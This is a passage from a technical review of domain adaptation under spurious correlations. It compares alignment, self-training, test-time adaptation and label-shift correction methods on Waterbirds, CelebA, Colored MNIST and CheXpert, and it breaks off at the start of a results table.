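The results were very different from those on the digits. On CelebA, all nine methods from DANN to ICON did worse than source-only training. On Waterbirds, five of them did, including DANN, which lost 12.6 points. MCD gained the most there, at 10.6 points, and ICON, a self-training method designed with spurious correlations in mind, gained 5.8. On Colored MNIST, source-only training misclassified 99% of the target data, and no method helped much.

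Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to the shortcut. They say that alignment methods match the background, gender or colour instead of the features that determine the label, and that pseudo-labelling methods train on wrong labels that the shortcut produced.

### How the distributionally robust method works

Kim and colleagues' own method trains a classifier for the worst case over a set of plausible target distributions, which they call an ambiguity set. It has four steps:

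1. Train a network on all the source data, then remove its last layer. What remains is a fixed feature map z(x).
2. Draw ten random subsamples from the source with replacement, each a fifth of its size, and fit a simple classifier p̂_k to each.
3. Give every target image x a soft pseudo-label, which is a weighted average of the ten classifiers' predictions.
4. Train a new classifier f to match the pseudo-labels, while an adversary changes the weights and moves the image's features to make f's loss as large as possible.

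The objective is

min over f, max over β, of the target average of [ max over z′ of ℓ( f(z′), Σ_k β_k p̂_k(y | x) ) ]

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and β₁ to β₁₀ are non-negative weights that sum to one. The features z′ must stay within a distance ε₁ of z(x), and the weights within a distance ε₂ of equal weighting. The first limit guards against a small and unrepresentative target sample. The second allows for uncertainty about which of the source classifiers suits the target. If both limits are zero, the method reduces to self-training on the averaged predictions, and on the digit transfers this did noticeably worse than moderate values.

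If the source has natural subgroups, such as several hospitals, each subgroup can replace a random subsample. Kim and colleagues used random subsamples in all their experiments, reasoning that if the source mixes different populations, some subsamples will by chance resemble one population more than the others.

This reasoning is less convincing for the shortcut datasets. Each pseudo-label is a weighted average of the ten classifiers' predictions, so if all ten give "landbird" the higher probability for a waterbird on land, the pseudo-label will too, whatever the weights. The classifiers probably make many of the same mistakes, because they use the same features and train on random parts of a source that contains no waterbirds on land. On Colored MNIST, where the source model was almost always wrong, the method reached only 7.5%.

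Group DRO reached 73.1% on Colored MNIST with target labels, so the low figure there does not mean that the task is impossible. That 73.1% may be close to the maximum. The paper describes the classes as the digits 0 and 1, but it uses 29,000 training images, more than twice the number of 0s and 1s in MNIST's training set. The classes are presumably 0–4 and 5–9, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' original version. If the labels are also as noisy as in that version, a rule based on shape would be right about 75% of the time.

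### Each target contains only one class

All examples in a single-group target share one label, as the appendix to Kim and colleagues' paper confirms. The Waterbirds target contains only waterbirds on land, with 56 unlabelled images for training and 642 for testing. The CelebA target contains only blond men, with 1,387 unlabelled images, and the Colored MNIST target contains 2,998 green digits from one class.

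The experiment therefore combines a broken correlation with an extreme label shift. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds make up 22.3% of the source and 100% of the target, and in CelebA, the share of blond people rises from 14.2% to 100%.

This label shift alone would make alignment fail, for the same reason as on Camelyon17. With perfect alignment and no errors on the source, DANN's classifier would predict "waterbird" for only 22.3% of the target, so its accuracy would be 22.3%, even if the features described only the bird and not the background. The corresponding figure for CelebA is 14.2%. DANN's actual accuracies of 35.8% and 23.5% lie between these values and those of source-only training. Imperfect alignment could produce such accuracies even if the shortcut had no effect.

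An experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who proved the lower bound for label shift, also supports this explanation. They tested DANN on the transfer from MNIST to USPS after removing 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the source. Target accuracy declined during training, although they had added no shortcut.

The label shift may also explain MCD's better result on Waterbirds. MCD requires only that two classifiers agree on each target image. It doesn't compare class proportions between the domains, so it can label every target image "waterbird" without penalty. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same argument applies to CelebA, where MCD scored 4.8 points below source-only training.

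The digit experiments show that small samples can hurt, and 56 target images are very few. But all nine methods also did worse than source-only training on CelebA, where scarcity matters less because there are 1,387 target images.

A single-class target also makes the 87.3% and 85.0% difficult to interpret. A classifier that always answered "waterbird" would score 100% on the Waterbirds target without learning anything about birds. Kim and colleagues' method could produce a classifier close to this one, because the final classifier trains only on target images. If ε₁ is large, the classifier must predict consistently over a wide region around each image, which favours giving every image the same answer. When the pseudo-labels lean towards the correct class on average, that answer is correct for every target image. Choosing ε₁ and ε₂ with ten labelled target images per class, as in the main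 results, would also favour such a classifier.

Whether this happened is unclear. Kim and colleagues could also be right that training for the worst case leads the model to rely on features that stay predictive. The reported accuracies cover only the minority group, and testing the same models on landbirds as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Tests on targets with every class

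A cleaner experiment keeps all the classes in the target and changes only how they relate to the shortcut. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) uses such targets, including a ten-class Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label 95% of the time in the source and is unrelated to it in the target. *Maximal Domain Independent Representations Improve Transfer Learning* (Li, Bertino and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed results for alignment methods.

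Their first test uses Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The target contains the same pictures upside down. To create a shortcut, they attach a ten-digit code for the correct class to each source image. In the target, the code indicates either a random class or the class that follows the correct one. Each code is equally common in both domains, so a discriminator given only the code cannot distinguish the domains. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

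| Code in the target | Source-only | DANN | DSN | MaxDIRep | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code in either domain | 20.0 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 88.1 |
| Gives the next class | 11.7 | 58.0 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 99.8 |
| Gives a random class | 13.8 | 53.6 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 87.9 |

DANN lost 6 to 10 points because of the code but remained about 40 points above source-only training. A network that relied entirely on the code would have scored 0% when the code gave the next class and about 10% when it was random. DANN's objective permits this failure, since a representation containing only the code would minimise both the source error and the alignment penalty, but the trained network still used the clothing.

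When the images are upside down but contain no code, alignment already gains 43.7 points over source-only training. Adding the code reduces that gain, so DANN's advantage under both shifts doesn't show that it can repair a broken correlation.

In their second test, Li and colleagues vary the strength of the shortcut. They keep only one colour channel of each photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Source images tend to keep the blue channel if their label is odd and the red channel if it is even. All target images keep the green channel. The columns show the percentage of source images whose colour matches their label's parity, from 50% (no correlation) to 100% (no exceptions).

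| Method | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DANN | 62.7 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 42.9 | 29.1 |
| DSN | 68.7 | 67.3 | 64.5 | 61.7 | 32.2 |
| MaxDIRep | 70.4 | 69.8 | 68.2 | 64.1 | 34.2 |

When the spurious correlation was 95%, as in Waterbirds, DANN lost about 20 points of accuracy. When the correlation had no exceptions, DANN lost about 34 points and kept slightly less than half its original accuracy, as did the other two methods. A network that still recognises the objects but has to guess whether the label is odd or even would be expected to keep roughly half.

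This result is surprising at first, because green never occurs in the source, so the distribution of a colour feature changes completely and alignment should penalise it. Li and colleagues suggest that a network can avoid the penalty by mapping target images to features that look like a random mixture of "red" and "blue". The feature distributions then match, but the colour feature gives no information about a target image's label. This resembles Zhao and colleagues' interval example, in which the feature extractor also treats the two domains differently.

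MaxDIRep, Li and colleagues' method, is meant to keep the network from discarding the signal. Like the older DSN, it splits the representation of an image into a part shared by both domains and a part specific to one, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the two. DSN only requires the parts to be orthogonal, so information about the object can end up in the domain-specific part. MaxDIRep penalises any information in that part, so the shared part has to describe nearly everything in the image.

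MaxDIRep works well when the source contains some examples that break the spurious correlation. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% of source examples, MaxDIRep was 21 points more accurate than DANN. At 100%, the difference was only 5 points. Keeping the signal in the features doesn't help much if the shortcut predicts the source labels at least as well.

*Interventional Domain Adaptation* reports a similar decline on photographs. It groups the 31 object types of Office-31 into two classes and adapts from Amazon product pictures to webcam images. In the source, one class is mostly red and the other mostly green, while each target image has one of four colours at random. DANN's accuracy dropped by 27.9% as the correlation between colour and class increased. On Office-31 without added colours, DANN raised average accuracy over six transfers from 70.1% to 74.3%.

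The same study estimates β, the best joint error, by training a classifier on the adapted features with the true labels of both domains. This error was higher for DANN's features than for the unadapted network's, even on the ordinary images. Alignment can therefore raise β in practice, as the theory allows, and still improve target accuracy.

Only one of these tests uses real faces and explicitly rules out label shift. Wu and colleagues, who developed JointDIP, built several versions of CelebA with the same class frequencies in every domain. Colour balance had the same relation to the label in the last source domain and the target, but the relation between a slightly open mouth and the label reversed. In a version where the mouth was strongly correlated with the label, a plain alignment method, DIP, relied on it and predicted poorly. Combining DIP with features that were stable across several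 source domains made it more reliable.

### DANN on Waterbirds with two definitions of a domain

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, tested DANN on the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, whose test sets contain all four groups. Their setting is not UDA, because they trained DANN with the labels of all training images. They tried two definitions of a domain. One separates images by shortcut value, such as a land or water background, and the other separates images that follow the spurious correlation from those that go against it. In both cases they inferred the domains from the predictions of an ordinary ERM model.

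| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| DANN, domains by shortcut value | 37.4 | 87.6 | 28.1 | 94.6 |
| DANN, domains by majority and minority | 67.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 88.7 |

The choice of domains changed DANN's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 30 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DANN fails because it aligns features regardless of class. The group sizes in the Waterbirds training set explain why this is much more harmful under one definition of the domains than the other.

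| Domains | Waterbirds in each domain | Water backgrounds in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Water and land | 85% and 2% | 100% and 0% |
| Majority and minority | 23% and 23% | 23% and 77% |

These percentages assume that the inferred domains are correct, which is only approximately true. When background defines the domains, the share of waterbirds differs between them almost as much as the background does, so DANN has to weaken features that describe the bird as well as the background. When the domains are the majority and the minority, the share of waterbirds is the same in both and only the background differs, so alignment penalises background features but not bird features. Even under these favourable conditions, and with labels for every image, DANN improved worst-group accuracy by only 4.7 points.

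CelebA offers no comparable advantage. Blond men are the group that goes against its correlation, so a minority domain made up of them would differ from the majority in hair colour, which is what the classifier has to predict. DANN's worst-group accuracy was 47.2%, about the same as ERM's.

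## When does self-training remove a shortcut, and when does it strengthen it?

Whether self-training removes or strengthens a shortcut depends on the classifier it starts from, because that classifier supplies the first training labels for the target. If the signal outweighs the shortcut on most target images, self-training can shrink the shortcut's weight, in some settings to zero. If the shortcut outweighs the signal, self-training makes the classifier rely more on the shortcut. In one experiment with coloured digits, self-training raised target accuracy from 82% to 91% when the link between colour and label in the source was 95%, but lowered it from 72% to 67% when the link was 97%.

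### Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation

Pseudo-labelling has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source images.
2. Predict the class of every target image and treat the most probable class as its label. Many versions discard images on which the classifier is unsure.
3. Train on these pseudo-labels, often together with the source labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated classifier.

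Entropy minimisation does without explicit labels. The entropy of a prediction that gives probability p(k) to class k is

H = −Σ_k p(k) ln p(k)

With two classes, the entropy H is 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction, 0.33 for 90/10 and 0 for complete certainty. Gradient descent on the average entropy over the target images makes each prediction more confident in the class that already has the higher probability.

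Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation can be equivalent. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues study a linear classifier that predicts one of two classes from the sign of a score w·x. They replace the entropy with a simpler function of similar shape, exp(−|w·x|), which is 1 when the score is zero and falls as the score moves away from zero. The pseudo-label y is +1 or −1, matching the sign of the score, so the supervised loss exp(−y w·x) equals exp(−|w·x|). Pseudo-labelling therefore makes the same updates as entropy minimisation here if it relabels the target data after every gradient step.

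Practical versions of self-training usually train for longer between relabellings. Chen, Wei and colleagues tried 3, 6 and 30 rounds of relabelling on coloured digits, and target accuracy rose each time. Entropy minimisation reached a higher accuracy in the same time.

### Why a broken correlation can help

Suppose the bird's shape contributes 2 to the score of a waterbird, and the background adds 1 if it is water and subtracts 1 if it is land. In the target, waterbirds appear equally often on both, so their scores are 3 and 1, and the average loss is (e⁻³ + e⁻¹)/2 ≈ 0.21. If the classifier ignored the background, both scores would be 2 and the loss would be 0.14. The background is now noise, and it raises the loss on land more than it lowers the loss on water. Gradient descent therefore reduces the background's weight, even without labels to show that the background is unreliable.

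Now suppose reeds hide half the bird, so its shape contributes only 0.5. The scores are 1.5 and −0.5, with an average loss of 0.41. Without the background, the loss would be 0.61, so gradient descent increases the background's weight, and the waterbird on land keeps its wrong pseudo-label.

The same calculation gives a general rule for a shortcut that adds or subtracts a fixed amount with equal probability. Self-training on an image lowers the shortcut's weight if the signal contributes more than the shortcut to the image's score, and raises it if the signal contributes less.

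### A theorem for linear classifiers

Chen, Wei and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. The classifier's input consists of signal features x₁ and shortcut features x₂, and its score is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. In the target domain, the two classes are equally common, and x₂ is Gaussian noise that is independent of both the label and the signal. The algorithm starts from the source classifier's weights, takes gradient steps to lower the average of exp(−|w·x|) over the target, and rescales the weight vector to length 1 after each step. The rescaling prevents the algorithm from lowering this loss just by making all the weights larger.

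The theorem needs assumptions about the data and about the starting classifier:

- **Separated clusters.** The signal features form clusters, each with a single peak that is neither too wide nor too sharp. The clusters lie far enough from the decision boundary for some classifier to achieve a low loss from the signal alone.
- **A decent start.** The source classifier already has a low loss on the target. Its signal weights have a length of at least ½, and the shortcut moves its scores only a little. With the constant of 0.03 that the paper suggests, the standard deviation of the shortcut's contribution can be at most about 0.17.

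Under these assumptions, the length of w₂ falls below any ε after a number of steps that grows only as log(1/ε). With a finite sample, the number of unlabelled examples needed grows as 1/ε⁴. This result does not cover the final accuracy, but a second theorem does when the signal is a single number with a Gaussian distribution in each class. In that case, if the source classifier's error on the target domain is below a certain threshold, the algorithm converges to the most accurate linear classifier.

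The starting point matters because the loss also has minima at which the classifier uses the shortcut.

### Two ways for the shortcut to grow

Chen, Wei and colleagues give two examples of failure. In one, the classifier ignores the signal, so the score is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average loss is 2 exp(σ²/2) Φ(−σ), where Φ(−σ) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below −σ. The top row of the table gives its values. The other rows give the average loss when the signal contributes 0.5 or 2 to an image's score.

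| Signal's contribution | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In the top row, relying more on the shortcut cuts the loss almost in half, while accuracy stays at 50%. The loss rises with σ only in the bottom row.

In the other example, the shortcut grows even though the classifier starts with a low loss. Suppose the signal contributes 10 to the scores of 95% of the images and nothing to the rest. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the average loss from 0.035 to 0.026. The 95% have almost no influence, because their loss is below 0.0001 either way. If the signal contributed 2 to the scores of the 95% instead, the average loss would rise from 0.18 to 0.22, and training would shrink the shortcut. To shrink the shortcut, self-training thus needs images that the classifier gets right but isn't yet certain about.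 The assumption that no cluster is too sharp rules out this failure.

### Tests on digits and faces

The same paper tests neural networks on versions of Colored MNIST and CelebA. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Shortcut in the source | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | Colour follows the digit 95% of the time | 82 | 91 |
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | Colour follows the digit 97% of the time | 72 | 67 |
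| Colored MNIST, two classes | Colour follows the class 80% of the time, otherwise random | 94 | 96 |
| CelebA, predicting gender | Hair colour always matches gender | 81 | 88 |

The classifier that got worse was 98% accurate on source test images, so its source accuracy did not indicate that it would get worse. Kim and colleagues' pseudo-labelling baselines, which hardly helped on Colored MNIST, started from a far worse classifier.

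The CelebA result is surprising because hair colour predicts gender perfectly in the source, which contains 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who are not blond. The 57,000 unlabelled target images have the natural proportions, in which most blond people are women. By the group sizes of CelebA's training set, the rule "blond means man" would be right only about 45% of the time, so a starting accuracy of 81% means that the network had learned a good deal from other features. The correlation also reverses in the target instead of just disappearing, a case the theorem does not cover. Most of the corrected predictions were for blond women, men who were not blond, and people with hats or unusual hairstyles.

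Chen, Wei and colleagues compared predictions before and after self-training on 10,000 test images from two-class Colored MNIST. Self-training corrected 349 predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong. They recoloured each digit 1,000 times and recorded how the score changed. The theory predicts that self-training moves a digit's average score over all colours further from zero without changing its sign, and reduces the spread between colours. This held for 9,251 images, including 271 of the 349 corrections. The theory also explains many of the new errors. When a digit's average score has the wrong sign, self-training makes the classifier misclassify that digit even in colours it used to get right.

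### ICON: agreement with source labels and target clusters

Ordinary self-training takes its first pseudo-labels from a classifier that may already rely on the shortcut. Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023), in *Make the U in UDA Matter*, try to avoid this with a method called ICON, for "invariant consistency learning". It finds groups among the target images without using the source labels, and then trains one classifier that has to agree with both the source labels and the target groups:

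1. A separate clustering layer sorts the target images into as many clusters as there are classes, by grouping images that have the same features among their largest.
2. The classifier f predicts class probabilities for pairs of images from the same domain. The similarity of a pair is s = f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ).
3. Training raises s for source pairs with the same label and target pairs from the same cluster, and lowers it for all other pairs.
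4. A penalty on the variance between the source and target pair losses keeps training from lowering one at the expense of the other.

With b = 1 for pairs that belong together and b = 0 for the rest, the loss for a pair is

pair loss = −[ b ln s + (1 − b) ln(1 − s) ]

For example, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.26, so the loss is 1.35 if the two images share a cluster and 0.30 if they do not. Because the loss is computed on pairs, ICON can use the clusters without matching them to classes. An ordinary classification loss on the source determines which output corresponds to which class, and on some datasets ICON also adds a self-training loss.

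Suppose the target clusters are waterbirds and landbirds, each on mixed backgrounds. A rule based on the background gives different predictions for two waterbirds in the same cluster, so it has a large loss, unlike a rule based on the bird.

Yue and colleagues describe two situations in which ICON fails. First, if backgrounds differ more than birds do, the clusters may follow the background, and ICON then reinforces the shortcut. Second, the correlation may be perfectly reversed, with every target waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Bird type and background then separate the two target clusters equally well, which is the same ambiguity as in Johansson and colleagues' example with points in a square. More varied target images would resolve this ambiguity.

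The next table shows how much each part of ICON adds to FixMatch, the self-training method it builds on here. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch alone | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| FixMatch with pair losses | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| Full ICON, with the variance penalty | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| ICON with k-means clustering | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| ICON with twice as many clusters as classes | 69.7 | 78.6 |
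| ICON with half as many clusters as classes | 67.5 | 76.2 |

Almost all of the gain disappears when the number of clusters is wrong. On WILDS 2.0, ICON matched or beat source-only training on all eight datasets, a much better record than the methods Sagawa and colleagues had tested. It reached 93.8% on Camelyon17, although most of the gain there came from the network's SwAV pretraining.

Most of these benchmarks measure changes in appearance, so they are weak evidence that ICON removes shortcuts. The exception is CivilComments. ICON's worst-group accuracy there was 68.8%, which was 2.2 points above source-only training and within a point of training with the true labels of the extra comments. ICON's mixed results in Kim and colleagues' tests are hard to interpret because ICON requires one cluster per class, and single-class targets could not meet that requirement.

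Results on VisDA provide some evidence that self-training can strengthen a shortcut even on a benchmark of style changes. The accuracy of FixMatch and of CST, another self-training method, rose early in training and then fell. Yue and colleagues found that, among pairs of target images that the classifier wrongly judged to be of the same or different classes, the share that the clustering layer judged correctly grew during training. The classifiers were therefore moving away from groups visible in the target. CST eventually labelled most knives as skateboards. Heat maps of the image regions behind its predictions suggest that it had learned to separate the rendered knives and skateboards by curved blades and flat boards, a difference that is much less clear in photographs.

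### Test-time adaptation on corrupted images

Test-time adaptation works without the source data and usually updates the model as each batch of target images arrives. The standard method, Tent, changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's features. It recomputes each feature's mean and spread from the current batch, then takes one entropy-minimisation step on the layers' scale and shift parameters.

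Self-training works well when noise or blur has degraded the images. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested Tent and two other methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to small photographs. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest strength. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

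Recomputing the feature statistics without entropy minimisation gained 12.2 points. Most of Tent's benefit on corrupted images therefore comes from a step with no obvious effect on a shortcut. New statistics can compensate for a darker or noisier image, but they don't train the network to stop using the background.

### DeYO: does a confident prediction depend on shape?

Later methods such as EATA and SAR skip target images on which the model is unsure, on the assumption that confident predictions are usually right. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that in the worst group of Waterbirds, the quarter of images with the most confident predictions (lowest entropy) had the lowest accuracy. In that group, a confidence filter therefore keeps the predictions that are most often wrong.

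They explain the harm with a linear classifier. An entropy step on an image with features v(x) and pseudo-label ŷ, +1 or −1, moves the weights in the direction ŷ v(x). They call the image harmful if the step narrows the gap between the two classes' average scores, which happens when

ŷ v(x) · (m₊ − m₋) < 0

where m₊ and m₋ are the average features of the two classes in the target. Suppose bird type and background are both coded as +1 for water and −1 for land, and each bird type appears equally often on both backgrounds. Then m₊ − m₋ = (2, 0). A landbird on water has v = (−1, 1), and if the classifier calls it a waterbird, the product is −2. The step is harmful however confident the prediction was, because confidence changes the size of the step and not its direction.

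Lee and colleagues' method, DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), adds a test of why the classifier is confident. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops:

PLPD = p(ŷ | image) − p(ŷ | shuffled image)

Shuffling destroys the bird's shape but leaves patches of water or forest intact. If the probability of "landbird" falls from 95% to 93%, the prediction probably came from the background, but if it falls to 55%, the shape mattered. DeYO updates the model only on images with low entropy and a large drop in probability, and gives more weight to images with lower entropy and larger drops.

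The table compares accuracy in per cent under broken correlations with accuracy on ImageNet-C, a larger set of corrupted photographs.

| Method | Colored MNIST, average | Colored MNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ImageNet-C, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4 | 20.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 | 18.0 |
| Tent | 57.1 | 9.8 | 83.0 | 54.1 | 43.1 |
| EATA | 60.8 | 18.0 | 82.4 | 52.4 | 47.8 |
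| SAR | 58.4 | 12.4 | 82.6 | 53.4 | 43.9 |
| DeYO | 78.2 | 67.4 | 87.4 | 73.9 | 48.6 |

Tent more than doubled accuracy on corrupted images but lowered worst-group accuracy on both shortcut datasets, Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell by almost 11 points while its average accuracy hardly changed, so reporting only the average would have hidden the loss. All five earlier methods that Lee and colleagues tested, including two not shown here, reduced worst-group accuracy on both datasets. DeYO raised worst-group accuracy by 47 points on Colored MNIST and by 9 on Waterbirds. On ImageNet-C, it beat EATA by less than a point.

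DeYO works without labels because it assumes that shape is the signal. That is true of birds and digits but may not be true of stained tissue, where texture could matter more. A shortcut can also have its own shape, such as a boat beside the bird, and shuffling would destroy both.

### Collapse, and why low entropy is not enough

Much of the work since 2025 deals with a different failure, in which the model assigns every image to one class. Doing so with full confidence brings the entropy to zero. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem partly to batch normalisation, whose statistics become unreliable when batches are small, mix several kinds of corruption or contain few classes. Models with other kinds of normalisation are more stable but can still collapse. As they collapse, their gradients first become very large and then almost vanish, and their features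 become strongly correlated. The paper's method, SAR², penalises these correlations and any bias of the features towards one class.

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) inserts a small extra layer before the classifier, which gives a second set of predictions. Training lowers the entropy of these predictions and penalises their distance from the ordinary ones. In a stress test, the models adapted only to ImageNet-C images they initially misclassified. Average accuracy on all images was then 52.0% with ZeroSiam, 29.8% with DeYO and 21.7% with Tent, compared with 29.0% without adaptation.

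Wrong pseudo-labels still matter. ImageNet-C has a thousand classes, so its errors probably point in many directions, while errors caused by a shortcut all point the same way. A classifier that sorts birds by background would also show no sign of collapse on the Waterbirds test set, because half the photographs have water backgrounds and it would predict each class half of the time.

Low entropy cannot reveal such a classifier either. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, point out that a two-class prediction has the same entropy if the probabilities swap places. One classifier that follows the bird and another that follows the background can therefore both have an entropy near zero, although they disagree on half of a balanced target. (The paper states that the error rates of two such classifiers differ unless all the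 images they disagree on share a label. In fact, they differ unless each classifier is right on exactly half of those images.)

Shamsi and colleagues also ran DeYO with five random seeds on blurred ImageNet-C photographs, one image at a time. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

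One proposed remedy is to adapt three copies of the normalisation parameters, discourage the copies from changing in the same way, and combine their predictions. Average accuracy rose from 76.9% with DeYO to 81.3% on Colored MNIST, and from 86.5% to 89.2% on Waterbirds. Using three copies without discouraging similar changes gave about half of each gain. The paper reports no worst-group accuracy for these datasets, so it is unclear whether the copies rely less on the shortcut.

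### What decides the outcome

Whether self-training removes or strengthens a shortcut depends mainly on whether the starting classifier relies more on the signal or on the shortcut. In the earlier alignment example, the signal is right 90% of the time, and the shortcut is right 95% of the time in the source. The best source classifier therefore gives the signal a contribution of ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2 and the shortcut a contribution of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. Because the shortcut outweighs the signal on every image, entropy minimisation strengthens it, and target accuracy stays at 50%.

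If the shortcut were right only 85% of the time in the source, its contribution would be 1.7, and self-training would shrink it. Accuracy would not improve, because the classifier's predictions would already follow the signal on every image. Accuracy can rise only if the images differ in clarity. Clear images then reduce the shortcut's weight, which corrects the predictions for unclear ones, as it did for many of the coloured digits.

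The target also has to contain enough images on which signal and shortcut conflict. Suppose the signal's contribution is fixed and larger than the shortcut's, and let m be the mix rate. The average of exp(−|score|) is then lowest when the shortcut's contribution is

½ ln( (1 − m) / m )

This shortcut weight is 0 at a mix rate of 50%, about 0.7 at 20% and about 1.5 at 5%. Self-training on a target with few conflicts therefore leaves much of the shortcut in place, and it strengthens the shortcut if the classifier started with a lower weight. More unlabelled images help with this only if they break the correlation more often.

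## Can unlabelled target data be used to correct for the changed correlation?

Unlabelled target data can be used to estimate how a shortcut relates to the label in the target domain, provided that inputs within each group have the same distribution in both domains and the source contains examples of every group. A method can then adjust the classifier's predictions for the new correlation instead of removing the shortcut. If the shortcut still carries information about the label in the target domain, even with the correlation reversed, this can give higher accuracy than ignoring the shortcut.

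### Rescaling the predictions

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, call their version of this idea test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA). It treats the label y and the shortcut z as one combined label, so two bird types and two backgrounds give four values, one for each group. The method assumes that the groups keep their look and that only their frequencies change:

p(x | y, z) = q(x | y, z), while p(y, z) and q(y, z) may differ

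This is the label-shift assumption, applied to groups instead of classes. A broken correlation changes how waterbirds look as a class, but waterbirds on land still look like waterbirds on land. The usual correction for label shift therefore works for groups:

q(y, z | x) ∝ p(y, z | x) × q(y, z) / p(y, z)

The first factor comes from a classifier that predicts the bird and the background together, which requires source images labelled with both. Counting these images gives the source frequencies p(y, z). Summing the results over the backgrounds gives the probability of each bird type.

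Suppose each of the two matching groups makes up 45% of source images and each of the two mismatched groups makes up 5%, while all four groups are equally common in the target. For one image, the classifier gives a probability of 1 to a land background and 0.30 to "waterbird".

| | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Source frequency | 0.05 | 0.45 |
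| Target frequency | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability × target ÷ source | 1.50 | 0.39 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The prediction changes from landbird to waterbird. Only 10% of source birds on land are waterbirds, so a score of 0.30 means that the bird itself looks much like a waterbird.

### Estimating the new frequencies

The target frequencies q(y, z) are unknown, and Sun and colleagues estimate them by expectation-maximisation (EM). The estimate starts at the source frequencies, and EM repeats two steps:

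1. Rescale the group probabilities of every target image, using the current estimate.
2. Average these probabilities over all target images. The averages are the new estimate.

Suppose that the background is always clear and that a bird's shape indicates the right type 90% of the time. With the source frequencies above, the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.50 for a bird on land that looks like a waterbird and 0.01 for one that looks like a landbird. In the target, half the birds on land look like waterbirds, so the first average is 26%, up from the initial 10%. Further rounds give 40%, 46% and 49%, approaching the true value of 50%.

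A classifier that used only the background would give every bird on land a 10% probability of being a waterbird. The average would stay at 10% in every round, so EM would never detect that the correlation had broken. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that EM needs a reasonably accurate classifier. The method's original paper introduced this assumption, but later work rarely mentions it.

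Sun and colleagues take two precautions. They train the classifier with logit adjustment, which separates the source frequencies from the network's own output. The network learns to recognise groups as if all four were equally common, which makes the background less useful for predicting the bird. They also calibrate the probabilities, so that about 30% of the images given a probability of 0.30 for a group belong to it. Calibration divides the network's raw scores by a constant and adds a correction for each group, both fitted on labelled source images.

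### Chest X-rays and other tests

Sun and colleagues tested TTLSA on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They resampled the data to create a source with a strong correlation between the two, and 21 targets that ranged from the same correlation to its complete reversal. The classifier used features from a network pretrained on other X-rays. These features revealed sex more reliably than the disease, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.86. (AUC is the probability that a random positive case receives a higher score than a random negative one.)

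Source-only training did steadily worse as the target differed more from the source. Classifiers trained to ignore the shortcut, including the logit-adjusted one without EM, had nearly the same AUC on every target. TTLSA matched them where disease and sex were unrelated, and did better where they were correlated in either direction. The pattern was the same on Colored MNIST, even when EM used only 64 unlabelled images. Without calibration, TTLSA did much worse than a version that used the true target frequencies.

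All of these targets are resampled from the same collection as the source, so each group looks the same in both domains. The results show that TTLSA can correct for new group frequencies, but they do not test the assumption that a group looks the same at a second hospital.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on four standard datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is negation words. Sun and colleagues selected models by average accuracy for the first two columns and by worst-group accuracy for the others.

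| Dataset | Average, source-only | Average, TTLSA | Lowest group, source-only | Lowest group, logit adjustment alone | Lowest group, TTLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
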